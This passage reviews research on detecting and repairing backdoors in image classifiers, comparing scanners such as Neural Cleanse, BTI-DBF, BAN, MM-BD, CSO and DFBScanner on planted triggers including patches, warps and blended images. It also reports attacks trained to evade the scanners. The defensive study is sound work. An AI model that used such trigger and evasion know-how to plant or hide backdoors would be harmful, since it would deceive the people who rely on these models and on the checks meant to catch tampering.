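FeatureRE's scores for warps and input-aware patterns are hard to reconcile with the 93% and 95% that its designers reported. This may be partly because the two teams measured different things. Xu, Huang and colleagues checked how the model classified the altered images, whereas FeatureRE's own rule checks the overwritten activations, which could succeed even when the images do not. The repair results fit this explanation. When Xu, Huang and colleagues used FeatureRE to repair CIFAR-10 models with warp backdoors, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 0.02%, so FeatureRE must have found relevant neurons even if its images were poor.

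The experiment's scores are also weaker evidence about detection than they appear, because every model tested had a backdoor. BTI-DBF would produce altered images for a clean model too, and one class would still be the most common prediction. The results show that BTI-DBF can identify the target class of a model already known to be backdoored, but they don't include a false-alarm rate.

### Do backdoor features always stand out?

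In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in BTI-DBF's mask. The formula doesn't limit the mask's size, so the optimiser can make the first term small by selecting nearly every feature, which leaves almost nothing for the second term to act on. In a layer with 8,192 activations, the mask's entries summed to 8,054 for a patch backdoor and 8,118 for a blended one.

In their tests on one network design, the original BTI-DBF caught 5 of 20 models with patch backdoors, 7 of 20 with warps and none of 20 with blended images. When they added a penalty on the size of the mask, it caught 18, 18 and 20. The original version did much worse in these tests than in the BTI-DBF paper, although here it had to decide whether a model was backdoored, not just identify the target.

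BAN, their own method, combines this corrected mask with noise in the model's weights. It multiplies each weight by a number close to 1, chosen to maximize the model's mistakes on clean images. A clean model's mistakes spread over many classes, but a backdoored model misclassifies more images as the target class, because the noise also activates the shortcut that the trigger uses. This effect varies from run to run, so BAN strengthens it by keeping only the features outside the mask. It flags the model if the mistakes then concentrate on one class. BAN can therefore identify a target class, but it does not produce a trigger.

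The next table adds up the results for three network designs on CIFAR-10, with 60 models in each row. BTI-DBF is the corrected version.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch backdoors caught | 56 | 46 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended images caught | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Warps caught | 34 | 47 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware patterns caught | 0 | 37 | 54 | 59 |
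| Fewer colour levels caught | 9 | 33 | 50 | 58 |

BAN classified 97% of the models correctly and FeatureRE 72.5%, well below the 93% its designers reported. FeatureRE and UNICORN both raised more false alarms than in their own tests, and UNICORN flagged 20 of the 60 clean models. Neither comparison is neutral, because each team tested its rivals' methods on models it had trained itself. BAN's own results also come from models its team trained, and they may be worse when others test it.

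Neural Cleanse, the oldest scanner in the table, caught the most blended-image backdoors. It also caught more patch backdoors than FeatureRE, UNICORN or the corrected BTI-DBF. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that these three methods rely on backdoor features that stand out from ordinary ones, and that patches and blended images do not produce such features.

The evidence is the model's cross-entropy when it uses only the features outside the mask. With the corrected mask, this was 0.26 for a patch backdoor and 0.20 for a blended one, so the model still typically gave the true class a probability of about 80%. The supposed backdoor features were mostly ordinary ones. A trigger can therefore cover the whole image without having a separate set of features in the model.

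The cross-entropy was 2.34 for warps and 2.25 for input-aware patterns, which the researchers interpret as a sign of strong backdoor features. But guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30. In these two models the mask had selected at least 90% of the layer, so the model may have had too little information left to classify anything. The figures show that patch and blended features are hard to separate, but they are weaker evidence that warp features stand out.

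### A common shift instead of common values

FeatureRE expects triggered images to have the same values on a few neurons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, expect the trigger to move every image's features by about the same amount in the same direction. Their detector, CEPA, lets each image have its own pixel change $\delta_x$, so it does not need a formula for filters, warps or patches. For a victim class $s$ and a suspected target $t$, it minimises

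$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\Big(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_x)-f(x)-\mu\big\|^2\Big)$$

$D_s$ is the set of clean images of class $s$, $p_t$ is the model's probability for class $t$, and $f$ gives the features in a hidden layer. The vector $\mu$ is the average shift in those features. The first term pushes the images towards the target class, and the second makes their feature shifts similar. CEPA keeps the pixel changes small without an explicit limit by starting them at zero and stopping as soon as about 90% of the images change class.

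The search will usually succeed for innocent classes too, because small, separate changes can fool most models. In that case, however, Li and colleagues expect each image to take a different route through the hidden layers. They also expect a backdoor to cause an unusually large shift, because the model has overfitted to the trigger. CEPA combines both signs by dividing the spread of the shifts, $\sigma$, by the length of their average:

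$$\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu\|}$$

If the shifts towards "bird" have an average length of 20 and a spread of 4, the ratio of spread to average length is 0.2. If the shifts towards "ship" have an average length of 6 and a spread of 9, the ratio is 1.5. CEPA looks for a class whose ratio is abnormally low compared with the others, much as Neural Cleanse looks for an abnormally small patch.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested a patch, a warp, a picture blended in at 15% and a faint chessboard that changes pixels by less than 1% of their range. They used ten clean images per class and describe the method as highly effective across these triggers. But the tests were limited. Most attacks were universal and had the same target class, and the only trigger tested on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was a patch.

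### Isolate Trigger: moving away from the original class

A search for a trigger that turns faces into one particular person may just produce that person's face. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by searching for a change that makes an image less like its own class, without aiming at a target class. Their scanner records which class the model then assigns to the image and how quickly the answer changes. If the model has a backdoor, the answer should change sooner, and usually to the attacker's target. This takes one search per image, however many classes the model has.

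The defender can then try to recover the trigger itself by training a small model on the available clean images and comparing how strongly the outputs of this model and the suspect model depend on each part of the picture. Assuming that genuine features of the subject have the strongest effect, the trigger a moderate one and noise the weakest, the scanner searches for the trigger only in the middle group. This step probably needs more than ten images per class, since they have to be enough to train a useful model.

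The pervasive trigger in these tests was a set of stripes across the whole image. Sun and colleagues score each class, not each model. On digits, their full method was 96% accurate and found 99% of the target classes, while Neural Cleanse was 85% accurate and found 11%. On traffic signs, the full method was 97% accurate and found 83% of the target classes, while Neural Cleanse was 95% accurate and found 10%.

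Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if one class in 43 is a target, a scanner that marks every class as clean is right 98% of the time. The share of target classes found is more informative, and it shows a large improvement over Neural Cleanse. But GangSweep, an older method that generates triggers with a GAN, found 81% of the target classes on traffic signs, almost as many as the new scanner. The researchers also aim to find and repair natural backdoors in clean models, so their scanner is not designed to show a buyer whether somebody tampered with a model.

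### What does a recovered trigger prove?

A working trigger shows that some limited change makes the model assign most of the defender's images to one class. It does not show what the attacker's trigger looks like, or even that anyone planted a backdoor. Clean models also have natural triggers, so the defender still needs a comparison with clean models or a test such as SFD.

Sun and colleagues measured how closely their recovered triggers matched the planted ones. The pixel differences appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1.

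| Planted trigger | Images the recovered trigger misclassifies | Average pixel difference from the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Small square, digits | 99% | 0.005 |
| Stripes, digits | 99% | 0.229 |
| Small square, traffic signs | 94% | 0.022 |
| Stripes, traffic signs | 82% | 0.290 |

The recovered squares are close copies of the planted ones. The recovered stripes work on most images, but they differ from the planted stripes at least ten times as much as the recovered squares differ from the planted squares. *REFINE* (2025), which argues against relying on inversion, gives a similar example in which BTI-DBF recovers a patch well, but when the planted trigger is a blended image, the recovered trigger looks very different from it.

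A defender only needs a recovered trigger that makes the model respond as it does to the planted one, but the two can differ even in the model's feature space. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured the distance in that space between recovered and genuinely triggered images. For blended images, FeatureRE's distance was 33.1 and BTI-DBF's was 1.8, yet FeatureRE still identified the right target 92% of the time. For warps, Neural Cleanse's images were closer to the real ones than UNICORN's (0.41 compared with 0.50), but Neural Cleanse identified the right target in only 16% of trials, compared with 86% for UNICORN. In these tests, closeness in feature space did not reliably indicate whether a method had found the right target.

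Successfully repairing a model does not prove that the defender recovered the real trigger, either. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which defenders who knew the target class reduced the attack success rate to below 30% by retraining, even when the "recovered" triggers were randomly generated images.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, go further and argue that a backdoor always responds to triggers other than the planted one. Across three image datasets and two network designs, their alternative triggers worked on 94% to 99.8% of images in models with blended-image backdoors and on 89% to 100% in models with warp backdoors. They then repaired CIFAR-10 models with BAN's repair method, which cut the planted triggers' success rates to 8% to 21%, but new alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images. Two of the four researchers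 had also worked on BAN, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

They conclude that detection should be easier than researchers had assumed, because a scanner has to find only one of the triggers that activate the backdoor. Repair should be harder, because removing one trigger leaves the others.

It is unclear whether these triggers use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues created a separate trigger for each image, and small changes tailored to one image can also fool clean models. Their main results do not include the same search on clean models. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary search that used no information about the backdoor's features succeeded on 94% to 100% of images with the same limit on pixel changes. The planted warps worked on 54% to 87% of images. They worked less often than the alternative triggers in all six models, which is odd if both use the same shortcut. Abad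 and colleagues respond that their triggers move the features in the same direction as the planted ones. They also say that the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that works on many images, which they leave for future work.

A weaker version of the claim has better support. Earlier pixel searches found compact patches that activate backdoors planted with much larger triggers or with warps. But not every change that resembles a trigger activates its backdoor, as tests with other warps and with swapped input-aware patterns showed.

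After repairing a model, a defender should therefore search it again for new triggers, as well as checking that the recovered one no longer works. If the new search finds something, the defender should run the same search on a clean model before drawing conclusions, because it might succeed there just as often.

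## Can a backdoor be detected without reconstructing its trigger?

Most of the methods so far search for an image change that activates the backdoor. BAN is an exception because it examines a model's mistakes under noise. Other methods also avoid reconstructing the trigger and measure how a backdoor affects a model's class scores or weights. They don't need a formula for a patch, filter or warp, which makes them attractive for detecting backdoors with pervasive triggers.

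### An abnormally large margin

A classifier calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class and chooses the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If an image's logits are 12 for bird, 5 for cat and 3 for ship, the margin for bird is 7.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, propose finding the largest margin that any image can produce for each class $c$:

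$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. The image $x$ can have any valid pixel values and does not have to show anything recognizable. The scanner, MM-BD, starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts the pixels of each to increase the margin, and keeps the largest margin it finds. It requires no clean samples and no assumption about how many victim classes the backdoor has.

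The researchers expect the target class to have a much larger maximum margin than the others. Training photographs of birds differ in species, pose and lighting, while a trigger looks much the same every time. The model therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers all the others. They argue that even a trigger that varies between images produces similar features inside the network.

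They also give a short derivation for a simple model whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels. Suppose that the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$, and that a trigger $v$, when added to a cat photograph $x$, makes the model answer "bird". Then

$$g_{\text{cat}}(x) - g_{\text{bird}}(x) \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_{\text{bird}}(x+v) - g_{\text{cat}}(x+v) \ge \tau$$

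In such a model $g(x+v) = g(x) + g(v)$, so adding the two inequalities gives

$$g_{\text{bird}}(v) - g_{\text{cat}}(v) \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to favour bird over cat by at least twice the margin required of an ordinary picture, because it must first cancel the evidence for cat. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove it. Both figures are minimums, so a class without a backdoor can still have a margin above $2\tau$. Real networks are also nonlinear, and a warp is not added to the image.

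To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is abnormal, MM-BD fits a bell-like curve with a long right tail to the margins of the other classes. If $H$ is the share of this curve below $r_{\max}$ and the model has $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$p = 1 - H^{K-1}$$

The scanner flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05. Suppose 99.9% of the curve lies below the largest margin. With ten classes, $p = 1 - 0.999^9$, or about 0.009, so the scanner flags the model. With 200 classes, $p$ is about 0.18, so the model passes. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index does not adjust for the number of classes in this way.

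If the curve fitted well, MM-BD would flag about 5% of clean models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) reports that MM-BD flagged clean models in 14% of trials on CIFAR-10, 24% on traffic signs and 22% on Tiny-ImageNet. Miller and Kesidis had also worked on MM-BD, so an unfair test is an unlikely explanation. Each figure comes from only ten clean models, scanned five times each, but all three are well above 5%.

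### Removing the class's own features

Yang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to classes that are easy to tell apart from all the others. Such a class can have a very large margin even in a clean model. In a backdoored model, its margin can be about as large as the target class's, so the target no longer stands out. But the target's margin comes partly from the trigger, while the other classes' margins come only from their own features. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), therefore discourages the search from using the features of the class being tested.

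Symmetric feature differencing also separates a class's features from a trigger's, but it needs an inverted trigger to examine, whereas CSO separates them as part of its search.

Some linear models illustrate the principle. In these models, an ordinary class's weights are a combination of its training images. If the search uses only inputs orthogonal to all of those images, meaning that their dot product with each image is zero, the class's score is zero. The target class's weights also include some triggered images from other classes. These images have a component orthogonal to every clean image of the target class, so the target can still score above zero.

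For a deep network, CSO uses the features of the last convolutional layer, written $A(x)$ for an image $x$. It first finds a feature mask $v_t$ for each class $t$ by applying BTI-DBF's mask formula to only that class's clean images $D_t$, whereas BTI-DBF uses one mask for all classes. The formula still doesn't limit the mask's size, but this should matter less for CSO, which uses the mask only to describe the class's clean images and doesn't treat the remaining features as the backdoor.

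The second step measures how much a candidate image $z$ resembles those clean images:

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\left(0,\ \frac{A(z)\cdot\big(v_t\odot A(x)\big)}{\|A(z)\|\,\|v_t\odot A(x)\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of features are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Negative values count as 0, so the search gains nothing from looking like the opposite of a bird. The scanner then solves

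$$\max_z\ \Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Big] - \lambda\,C_t(z)$$

and uses the margin of the resulting image as the class's statistic. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 400, to give the margin and the penalty roughly equal influence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary search gives a margin of 120 for bird, the backdoor's target class, and 110 for ship, so bird does not stand out. With the penalty, ship might fall to 30, since nearly everything that raises its score looks like a ship. Bird might fall only to 90, because the search can still use the model's response to the trigger.

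### How well does CSO detect pervasive triggers?

The next table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10. Each rate covers ten backdoored models, each scanned five times. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the correct target class. CSO used ten clean images per class.

| Trigger | Universal: MM-BD | Universal: with CSO | One victim class: MM-BD | One victim class: with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
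| Small patch | 82% | 92% | 66% | 96% |
| Faintly blended small patch | 98% | 100% | 52% | 84% |
| Faint chessboard, whole image | 100% | 100% | 32% | 78% |
| Warp | 90% | 88% | 0% | 20% |
| Input-aware pattern | 76% | 84% | 10% | 48% |
| Fewer colour levels | 0% | 36% | 0% | 36% |
| Reflection | 76% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

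CSO also reduced MM-BD's false alarms from 14% to 4%. On the same models, UNICORN detected 56% of the universal warps but also flagged 48% of clean models. The "blended" trigger in these tests covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so the high scores on it don't show whether the methods can detect an overlay on the whole image.

Results on whole-image triggers are good for universal backdoors, except when the trigger is a reduction in colour levels. They are much worse when the backdoor has only one victim class. The original MM-BD paper claims accurate detection for any number of victim classes, but here MM-BD's detection rate for the chessboard trigger fell from 100% to 32%, and it detected no warps. CSO did better but still missed label-specific warps in 80% of trials. These backdoors worked on 91% of their intended images, so weak backdoors don't explain the misses.

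A label-specific backdoor tends to affect classes it was not meant to. A patch intended for one victim class also caused models to classify 54% of images from the other non-target classes as the target class. When Yang and colleagues trained models in which this figure was 25%, CSO's detection rate fell from 96% to 70%, and MM-BD's from 66% to 40%.

Most of these models were trained on very few triggered images, just enough for the backdoor to work about 90% of the time. This makes them harder to detect than the models in most earlier studies. When 10% of the training images carried the trigger, MM-BD with CSO detected 96% of the backdoors that used universal warps, 96% of those that used input-aware patterns and 88% of those that used colour reductions. The signal these scanners measure is therefore stronger in some backdoored models than in others, even when the backdoors work about equally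 well.

Detection rates also varied between datasets. With CSO, MM-BD detected every universal warp on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, but only 36% and 28% of the input-aware patterns, respectively. It detected the chessboard in 48% of trials on both, compared with 100% on CIFAR-10.

Like symmetric feature differencing, CSO assumes that the trigger does not consist of the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption by blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures, with "dog" as the target class. As the blending weight of the pieces rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the detection rate fell from 100% to 90%. Inside the network, the average cosine similarity between triggered images and clean dog pictures rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the similarity of about 0.67 among clean dog pictures.

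This is encouraging, but each piece was only 8 by 8 pixels, or 6% of the picture, and EX-RAY did badly in its own dog test only when the triggers were larger. The new test did not include triggers that large, so it gives no reason to think CSO handles large triggers of this kind better.

CSO did worse against two attacks that give triggered and clean images similar internal representations in the network. Its detection rates were 40% and 60%, still higher than the 0% and 4% for MM-BD alone.

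### Looking for the mark in the later layers

MM-BD adjusts pixels and passes them through the whole network. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method, FreeEagle, that instead cuts the network partway through its feature-extracting layers and feeds artificial activations into the later part. FreeEagle adjusts these activations to make each class's logit as high as possible, then looks for a class with an abnormal result. The defender needs no images.

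Yu and colleagues tested FreeEagle on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. It flagged 38% of the backdoored models and 12% of the clean ones. The test covered patches, blended images, warps, input-aware patterns and several kinds of faint noise, but the paper does not give separate results for each.

Their own method, DFBScanner, reads only the weights of the final layer and runs no search at all. This layer gives each class $i$ a list of weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, called the bias. If $f(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from image $x$, the logit of class $i$ is $w_i\cdot f(x) + b_i$. Suppose the trigger changes the features by $\delta$. For the model to choose the target $t$ over another class $j$ by a margin of $\Delta$, it must satisfy

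$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j) \ge \Delta$$

If the picture shows a cat and $j$ is cat, the first term is usually negative, because the model correctly scores cat higher than bird. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can make them large enough by increasing the target's weights in the direction of $\delta$ or by raising its bias. A large enough $\delta$ would also work, so the formula does not guarantee an anomaly in the final layer, but Yu and colleagues found one in most backdoored models.

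The anomaly takes different forms. In a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, a blended trigger left the target class's weights looking ordinary but gave that class the highest bias. In other models, the weights had an unusually long tail of low values. An older scanner that checks only the average weight caught 64% of the backdoored models and flagged 11% of the clean ones.

DFBScanner therefore combines up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight, the overall length of the weight list, the bias, and how far a class's weights point away from those of other classes. It averages the indicators into one score per class, which gives a ten-class model a list $s$ of ten scores. It compares this list with $\bar{s}$, the average list from clean models, and flags the model if

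$$\frac{s\cdot\bar{s}}{\|s\|\,\|\bar{s}\|} < \lambda$$

The class with the highest score is then the suspected target.

Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, covering four datasets, 12 network designs and ten attacks. It caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 0.95%, but that is for a smaller set of 1,410 models. On CIFAR-10, the scanner caught 90% of the backdoored models and flagged 7% of the clean ones. It caught only 66% of the backdoored models with the smallest network design.

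These results pool all the attacks, but the total number of misses limits how many backdoors of any one type the scanner can have missed. On traffic signs, it missed about 41 of 2,580 backdoored models, and each attack had 258 models. Even if every missed model had a warp backdoor, the scanner would still have caught 84% of the warps. The same calculation gives at least 87% for Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it missed about 59 models and each attack had 60, so in principle it could have missed almost every warp.

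The paper's description of DFBScanner as needing no data is true only after someone has configured it. To choose the indicators and thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models with the same datasets, network designs and attacks as the test models. When they configured it with a random half of the attacks for each design and dataset, it detected 88% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 97% to 98% on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. This is good evidence that DFBScanner can detect attacks that weren't used to configure it, at least when it has been configured for the same dataset and network design.

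Another version of the method is for someone who downloads many similar models and suspects that a few have backdoors. It sets the average and the threshold from the downloaded models, so this step needs no separate clean models. With up to three backdoored models in each group, it found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This version would suit a model-sharing site better than a buyer with a single model.

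DFBScanner is weak against attackers who know how it works. Yu and colleagues trained two sets of models to avoid it. Its detection rate fell to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on traffic signs for one set, and to 12% and 2.5% for the other. Attack success in the second set also fell by 8 to 9 percentage points.

### Why do the results for MM-BD disagree?

MM-BD did poorly on the 1,410 models in the DFBScanner study. It caught 39% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21% of the clean ones, even though Yu and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each dataset and network design.

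Their results vary by network architecture, and they point out that MM-BD's designers had tested few architectures. For various patches on CIFAR-10, MM-BD caught 28 of 32 backdoored models with EfficientNet but only 2 of 32 with GoogLeNet. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because MM-BD caught only 8 of 32 with ResNet-18, while Yang and colleagues measured a detection rate of 82% on the same architecture. Weak backdoors are also an unlikely cause, since 10% of the training images carried the trigger.

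The two teams used different patches and training procedures, and either could affect how strongly a model overfits to its trigger. Until someone identifies the cause, passing MM-BD is weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Training a network to recognise backdoored networks

DFBScanner uses indicators chosen by hand. A metanetwork, which is a neural network that takes another neural network as input, can instead learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones if it has enough examples of both. Meta-Neural Analysis, which had little success with reflections in the EX-RAY tests, also learns from examples.

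A graph metanetwork represents the model as a graph, with a node for each channel and an edge for each connection. The edges carry the model's weights. Each node repeatedly combines its own information with its neighbours', a process called message passing. The order of the channels within a layer does not affect what a model does. A graph metanetwork can ignore this order, so it does not have to learn that reordered copies are the same model.

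A ResNet-18 represented as a graph has about 10,000 nodes and 1.4 million edges. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) processes this graph once, then merges each layer into a single node. This leaves 43 nodes and 50 edges, so further steps take little compute and information can pass between distant layers.

They trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each of three triggers on CIFAR-10. Each backdoored model had a clean twin with the same settings and random seed, and each pair went entirely into either the metanetwork's training set or its test set. The metanetwork therefore could not succeed just by recognising the settings of a model it had already seen. The table shows the ROC-AUC for each trigger.

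| Detector | Patch | Faintly blended patch | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph metanetwork without merging | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The best version ranked the warp models almost perfectly, while the metanetwork without merging did little better than guessing. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that recognising a backdoor requires combining information from distant layers. But a far simpler detector, which uses only a few summary statistics of each layer's weights, did nearly as well. Warps seem to change the weights of these models in a fairly obvious way, and the metanetwork without merging may have done poorly simply because it overfitted to a small training set.

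The mark may be obvious because of how the researchers built the models. Triggered images made up 5% to 50% of the training data, averaging about 28%, compared with 5% for the warps in the CSO tests. Each detector was also trained and tested on the same kind of trigger, network design and dataset. The near-perfect scores show that a backdoor can be detected from the weights under these conditions, but not that a metanetwork trained on warps would detect a reflection.

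### What does the defender give up?

Skipping trigger reconstruction saves the defender a lot of time. Yu and colleagues measured the scanning times below, which exclude loading the model and preparing any reference models. DFBScanner ran on a CPU and the others on a GPU.

| Scanner | What it needs besides the model | Time per CIFAR-10 model | Time per Tiny-ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images | 6.4 minutes | more than 24 hours |
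| FreeEagle | Nothing | 75 seconds | 30 minutes |
| MM-BD | Nothing | 16 seconds | 30 minutes |
| DFBScanner | Reference models | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

CSO adds modestly to MM-BD's running time and requires a few clean images per class. In tests of CSO, five images per class worked nearly as well as ten. A hierarchical metanetwork examines a model in a fraction of a second, but someone must first train hundreds of clean and backdoored models to use as its training data.

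The need for reference models is a serious limitation. Wang, Xiang and colleagues rule them out in their setting, because a defender who has a clean model for the same task could use that model instead. This objection is strong for a single buyer but weaker for a site that hosts thousands of models, because the site can spread the work of building the reference set over all of them.

Detection without reconstruction also gives the defender less evidence. A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can put it on new images, count how many change class and compare its features with the natural differences between classes. A large margin or an odd set of weights allows none of these checks. It may point to a target class, but the defender can't tell from it whether the cause is a planted trigger, an unusually distinctive class or unbalanced training data.

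Repair is harder too, because many methods retrain the model on images that carry the recovered trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues offer an alternative that only needs a few clean images. They limit how strongly each neuron can respond, on the assumption that a trigger produces abnormally large activations. If $Z$ holds the upper limits, with $z_l$ for those in layer $l$, and $\bar{g}_c$ is the logit of class $c$ with these limits in place, they minimise

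$$\frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big(\bar{g}_c(x;Z) - g_c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{l}\|z_l\|$$

The first term keeps the logits of the clean images $D$ unchanged, and the second pushes the limits down. For example, if a neuron never exceeds 10 on clean images but reaches 60 when the trigger is present, a limit of 12 removes most of its response to the trigger without affecting clean images. The method adjusts $\lambda$ to keep accuracy on the clean images above a chosen level, such as 95%. It came second in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition. Because the method does not target one recovered trigger, it might also weaken alternative triggers that survive ordinary repair. However, it can only help if the backdoor relies on unusually large activations.

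### Checking individual images

Some detectors examine each input image while the model is in use. Beatrix records which feature maps tend to respond together on clean images and flags inputs that produce an unusual combination. Layer-wise feature analysis compares an input's features with those of clean images from the class the model predicts, at the layer where triggered and clean images differ most. Both can handle triggers that vary between images because they examine the model's response rather than the pixels. However, they test whether an image contains a trigger, not whether the model has a backdoor. According to Yu and colleagues, such detectors also often confuse triggered images with ordinary images that are hard for the model to classify.
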